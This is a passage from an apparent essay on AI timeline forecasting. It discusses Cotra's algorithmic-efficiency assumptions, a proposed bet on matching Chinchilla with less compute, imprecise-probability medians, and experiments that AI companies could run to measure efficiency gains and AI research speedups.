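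She then chose a slower rate than most of these measurements showed, because the measured tasks were narrow and had clear scores that many researchers could work directly to improve, whereas nobody could yet practise training a transformative AI. She also argued that such a system might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Both arguments were reasonable, and she acknowledged that some readers would prefer to adjust the rate the other way.

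Cotra lengthened the AlexNet halving time from 16 months to two and a half years, which cut the projected gain over a decade from about 180x to 16x. Epoch AI later estimated gains of 3x a year, which compounds to 59,000x over the same period. So even the unadjusted AlexNet figure would have been far too slow, which Alexander's review attributes to how easy the target had become.

According to the review, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, compared with 10.7x on Epoch AI's figures. On a log scale, efficiency accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. Most of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra left out. In a 2025 assessment, John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's successor model, and the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

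This is good evidence that Cotra's input was wrong, because her assumed 1.3x a year is below the later estimate's interval of 1.5x to 64x. It is weaker evidence that her date of 2050 was wrong. That year is still far off, and Alexander can compare her date only with newer forecasts, which depend partly on the efficiency assumptions that Johnson disputes.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that correcting one number would not have rescued Cotra's report. It says that averaging several estimates helps only if the method that produces them works, and that Cotra was estimating things nobody understood. It also attributes much of the recent progress to models that spend more compute on answering questions. GPT-5 used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last. This explanation overlaps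 with efficiency gains, because efficiency estimates based on training compute include much of the benefit of spending more compute on answers.

According to the same critique, rough guessing works when the errors partly cancel. If a calculation multiplies five guesses, each off by about a factor of two, the answer is off by a factor of about 4.6. Guessing works much less well for growth rates, because the errors compound. Cotra's rate was too low by a factor of about 2.3 a year, which becomes a factor of around 150 after six years. A forecaster should therefore put far more work into the efficiency rate than into a one-off quantity with the same uncertainty.

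Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for treating algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices as single values instead of ranges. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. A wide range for efficiency would have helped, but only if it included rates well above the only good measurement available. Johnson's request that modellers label their conjectures applies as much to Cotra's slow rate as to the fast one in AI 2027.

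### Reporting a range of medians

In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's scenario, a commenter named Anthony argued that a wide probability distribution is not enough. He accepted that forecasting AGI matters and requires intuitive estimates, but rejected Lifland's conclusion that forecasters should publish their best estimates anyway. He argued that an intuition is only as reliable as whatever produced it, and that people forecasting AGI get almost no feedback to train theirs. Experts also continue to disagree after hearing each other's arguments.

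Anthony's alternative was to report imprecise probabilities. An imprecise forecast consists of several distributions that the forecaster has no evidence for choosing between, so the median itself is a range, whereas ordinary uncertainty is a single distribution, perhaps a very wide one, with a definite median. By his rule, forecasters who waver between 40 and 50 for a median and can't give a reason to prefer either should include both numbers and everything between them. The range can still exclude some answers, and he thought AI progress was fast enough to make 2060 an unreasonable median date for AGI.

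In the original AI 2027 loop, for example, Lifland's median for the multiplier at the superhuman coder was 8.5 and Jurkovic's was 5.5, and neither number was measured. Published efficiency rates of 3x to 10x a year put software's share of progress between 42% and 60%. With these multipliers and shares, 60 months of required progress takes between 29 and 38 calendar months. A forecaster following Anthony's rule would report that whole range as the median. If the forecaster also had no basis for preferring a large multiplier to none, the range would extend to 60 months.

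One person replied that Anthony was arguing against having probabilities for any unprecedented event, since he wouldn't state a median. This person said forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions and asked why this one should be different. Anthony answered that forecasts should become gradually less precise as events become less familiar, and that success on ordinary questions doesn't establish how precise anyone can be about AGI. He also responded to the argument that a model makes its creators' reasoning visible, saying that imprecise numbers would do this more honestly.

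He is right about the inputs that have no data behind them. Readers could take a single median of 8.5 to mean that someone had a reason for choosing it over 5.5, and they can't tell from the output that nobody did. But an imprecise forecast gives less guidance to people who have to act on it. If one plan is best for an arrival in 29 months and another for an arrival in 60, they can't choose between them from the range alone. A modeller could report both a range, to show how much the evidence narrows the forecast, and a single number labelled as a personal judgement.

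### Johnson's bet

Johnson proposed to test the efficiency trend with money. He bet that no future model would match the general performance of Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind introduced in March 2022, with a compute saving equivalent to 3.5x a year since Chinchilla's release. According to DeepMind (2022), Chinchilla beat three models 2.5 to 7.6 times its size on nearly all of seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, trivia, reading and common sense.

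Johnson would stake $5,000, and the other side would pay him $500 a month for up to 60 months, as long as no model met the condition. He would break even after ten months, in about April 2026. If the chance of a qualifying model were the same every month, the bet would favour him as long as that chance was below about 9% a month, or two-thirds over a year, so he could offer it without being anywhere near certain that no model would qualify.

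Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The table shows how the required compute saving grows, and what saving to expect at two possible rates of efficiency gain.

| Date | Saving required | Largest qualifying training run | Saving at 3x a year | Saving at 4.6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | about 60x | 1 × 10^22 FLOP | 34x | 130x |
| April 2026 | about 150x | 4 × 10^21 FLOP | 81x | 450x |
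| December 2026 | about 350x | 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP | 175x | 1,300x |

In principle, the bet is a good test, because Johnson would win on every date if efficiency improved at the 3x a year estimated from language-model loss and lose on every date at the 4.6x he attributed to AI 2027. He called it an obvious win for the forecasters, because even the slowest case in their model implied a larger saving than he required. Lifland corrected one of Johnson's figures for spring 2025 from 143x to 114x, which was still about twice the threshold. Lifland also replied that the slowest case in a simplified model wasn't the slowest outcome he considered possible.

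Apparently nobody accepted the bet. Johnson's opponents disputed its terms. One objected that the proposed benchmarks don't measure usefulness in software engineering or AI research, so they might miss rapid progress in reinforcement learning. He suggested using GPT-4's performance as the target, measured on either SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, or METR's tasks. Under those terms, a model released two years later should match GPT-4 with a tenth of the compute.

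Johnson's example was the DeepSeek-V3 comparison described earlier. He first estimated a nearly tenfold saving in compute, then corrected it to about sixfold, and pointed out that efficiency gains of 3.5x a year would require a ninefold saving. He also mentioned the common suspicion that DeepSeek had distilled another company's model, but chose not to press it. His opponent replied that DeepSeek-V3's lead over GPT-4 was especially large in mathematics and competitive programming, and that GPT-4 had been efficient for its time, since competitors took a while to match it.

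The opponent also noted that companies now rarely train compute-optimal models at a tenth of GPT-4's budget. This problem is worse for the original bet. To qualify in December 2026, a model with 1.2 billion parameters could train on at most about 240 billion tokens. Developers normally train small models for release on far more text, because extra training improves a model without making it more expensive to run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, took roughly half as much compute as Chinchilla, far too much to qualify.

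Johnson could therefore win because nobody had tried to train a qualifying model. The computing for an attempt would be cheap. The largest qualifying run in December 2026 would take about 1,200 hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at 40% of its rated speed. Finding the right data and methods would cost more than the chips, but a university group could afford it. A good version of the bet would pay someone to train the model, so that the attempt gets made.

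Lifland's objection that catch-up measures miss frontier progress also applies to the bet, and scale-dependent methods make the problem worse. To win against Johnson, someone has to use modern methods with a tiny fraction of Chinchilla's compute, where scale-dependent methods help least. If a method's advantage grows as compute to the power 0.2, using 1/350 of the compute divides that advantage by 3.2. A win for Johnson would therefore show that catch-up progress towards a 2022 target was slower than 3.5x a year, but frontier progress could still have been faster.

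The bet does help show how long a measured catch-up rate can last. Scher's median estimate was 16x a year, from trends covering at most a few years. If that rate had applied to Chinchilla's performance since March 2022, a developer could match Chinchilla by December 2026 with 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour on one H100. That is not believable, because Karpathy's nanochat needs $73 of computing just to match GPT-2, a far weaker model. Catch-up gains seem to be fast just after a model first reaches a level of performance and slower later. Johnson was right to ask for rates that hold over several years, although Scher never claimed that his would hold for one old target.

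### Evidence for the past rate

Claim (a), the rate of past efficiency gains, is the easiest to settle because researchers can rerun old training recipes. They would take a complete recipe from each of several years, including its data and post-training, and train models with it at a series of compute budgets. The studies of scale-dependence and training data have done parts of this, mostly with very small models. A convincing experiment would reach budgets of at least 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP and tune each recipe separately at each scale.

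Such an experiment would measure both catch-up progress, by comparing the curves at the same level of performance, and frontier progress, by comparing them at the same large budget. The researchers should also publish a prediction for the largest run before they start it. If the old recipe does much better or worse than predicted from its smaller runs, there is little reason to trust extrapolations to still larger budgets.

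The cost is manageable. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% of the chip's rated speed, or roughly $2 million at $3 an hour. Repeating an old recipe at GPT-5's scale, about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would cost around $100 million, which a few organisations could pay. But the smaller experiment would already provide much better evidence than comparisons between unrelated models.

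Retraining would also reduce the influence of unusual models. When Shah reexamined Scher's data, he found that one of the trends depended heavily on EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters whose high score he couldn't explain. Its developer might have found a major improvement, distilled it from a larger model or trained it too closely for the benchmarks. Researchers can't tell which from public scores, but they could find out by training the same model with and without the suspected ingredient.

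The high estimates of past progress would be less credible if the gains mostly disappeared on new tests written after every recipe was fixed, or if they shrank once researchers included the compute for the larger models that supplied training data. They would also be less credible if newer recipes improved by less than 2x a year at a fixed large compute budget. By the logarithmic formula, software would then account for less than about a third of total progress when compute grows 4.6x a year, and the AI 2027 assumption of equal shares would be wrong. An improvement near 5x a year would support that assumption.

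AI companies could provide much of this evidence without training new models. They know how much compute their past models used, what they spent on post-training and generated data, and which models they distilled. They presumably have records of the tests that led them to adopt each new method. A company could publish the combined gain from all its changes over a year, measured at several scales, without describing any of the changes.

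### Evidence from slower compute growth

Claim (b) needs data from a period in which efficiency and compute stop growing together. More years of the same steady growth would make the estimate of the past rate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether efficiency gains depend on compute growth. The most direct evidence would be a large company whose compute growth slows sharply while its efficiency gains continue.

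A forecaster should state the competing predictions before such a slowdown begins. The production function in the earlier section gives several, all consistent with a past gain of 3x a year. If compute growth halves and staff numbers keep growing as before, the gain stays at 3x if progress depends only on labour, falls to 2x with Ho and Whitfill's weight on compute, and to 1.7x if progress depends only on compute. Researchers would have to measure the gains by retraining models at a fixed scale. Otherwise, an old method's growing advantage at larger scale could look like a new discovery.

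This test would be slow. With yearly shocks of K = 0.5, the average over n years has a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √n. Separating 3x from 2x by two standard deviations takes

n = (2 × 0.5 ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2))² ≈ 6 years

Distinguishing 3x from 1.7x takes about three years. Both figures assume that the earlier 3x is exactly right and that efficiency adjusts to the slowdown immediately, although the adjustment may take a year or more. Data from several companies would help only if their good and bad years didn't coincide, but those years probably often coincide because companies learn from each other. The answer could come too late for a forecast about the next five years.

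A company could find out sooner by giving similar research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute, keeping their staffing the same, and measuring the efficiency gain from each team's work at a common scale. It could then repeat the trial with different numbers of researchers and the same compute. In the production function, ε is the weight on compute and λ is the immediate effect of extra research effort. A 1% rise in compute raises the pace of research by ε × λ percent, and a 1% rise in labour raises it by (1 − ε) × λ percent. The two results together would therefore give both ε and λ, neither of which can be identified from past growth rates.

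Such a trial would still miss some things. Teams borrow each other's ideas, and six months is too short to show whether ideas are getting harder to find. A team might also cope well with little compute because the rest of the company is running large experiments. But even a rough result would considerably narrow the range of possible values for ε, which is currently 0 to 1.

Claim (b) would be less plausible if teams with half the compute found half as much improvement, or if a company's efficiency gains fell soon after its compute growth did. Continued gains from better data and post-training at a constant scale would support it. To test this, companies would need to disclose their research headcount and their monthly research compute, separately from compute for final training runs and customers. Unreleased improvements matter too, because a company short of compute may keep finding better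 methods before it has enough compute to train a large model with them.

### Evidence for the progress multiplier

A measurement is useful for claim (c) only if it predicts how quickly efficiency will improve afterwards. Current evidence is mostly faster coding, staff estimates and one company's benchmark trend, and predicting future software progress from any of these involves guesswork.

A better trial would assign AI help to whole research projects instead of single programming tasks. Every project would get the same number of researchers and the same experiment compute, and the outcome would be how much training compute the resulting methods save. Few companies would agree to have some researchers work without AI for months, but companies could randomly assign the newest model to some projects and a year-old model to others. This would measure how much one year of AI progress speeds up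 research, the most important input to a forecast of compounding progress.

The company would then use the trial result to predict how fast efficiency will improve. Suppose efficiency would improve 3x a year without AI help, and the trial finds that AI speeds up software progress by a multiplier of 2.1, the value implied by METR's central estimate for Anthropic. The predicted gain is then 3^2.1, or about 10x a year. With yearly shocks of K = 0.5, the difference between 10x and 3x is about 2.4 standard deviations, so a single year of good data could provide fairly strong evidence. A multiplier of 1.3 predicts a gain of only 4.2x a year, and confirming that from the trend alone would take around nine years.

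A large speedup on coding tasks followed by no increase in efficiency gains would count against the multiplier, but not conclusively, because ideas might have become harder to find over the same period and AI might have kept efficiency gains from declining. The projects with older models provide a comparison, because they face the same problems at the same time. If they found improvements just as quickly as the projects with the newest model, the newest model would not be adding to the pace of research. If efficiency gains accelerated equally in both groups, the cause would more likely be a new source of data or some other change outside the trial.

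One successful prediction would still provide little evidence about the multipliers of 25 to 2,000 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned to future systems. To test those, a company would have to repeat the trial with each new model, record how the multiplier rises with capability, and predict the next result before running the trial. Each correct prediction could then justify confidence about one more model. A multiplier that levelled off while models kept improving at coding would suggest that experiment compute or human decisions had become the limit.

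Only AI companies can run these trials at the scale that matters. They also hold the logs of which research AI performed, the results from unreleased models and the compute assigned to each project. An outside organisation would need access to the complete records, including failed projects, because a company could otherwise report only the projects that AI had helped. The organisation could publish the multiplier, its error range and the prediction for the next year, while keeping the research methods secret.
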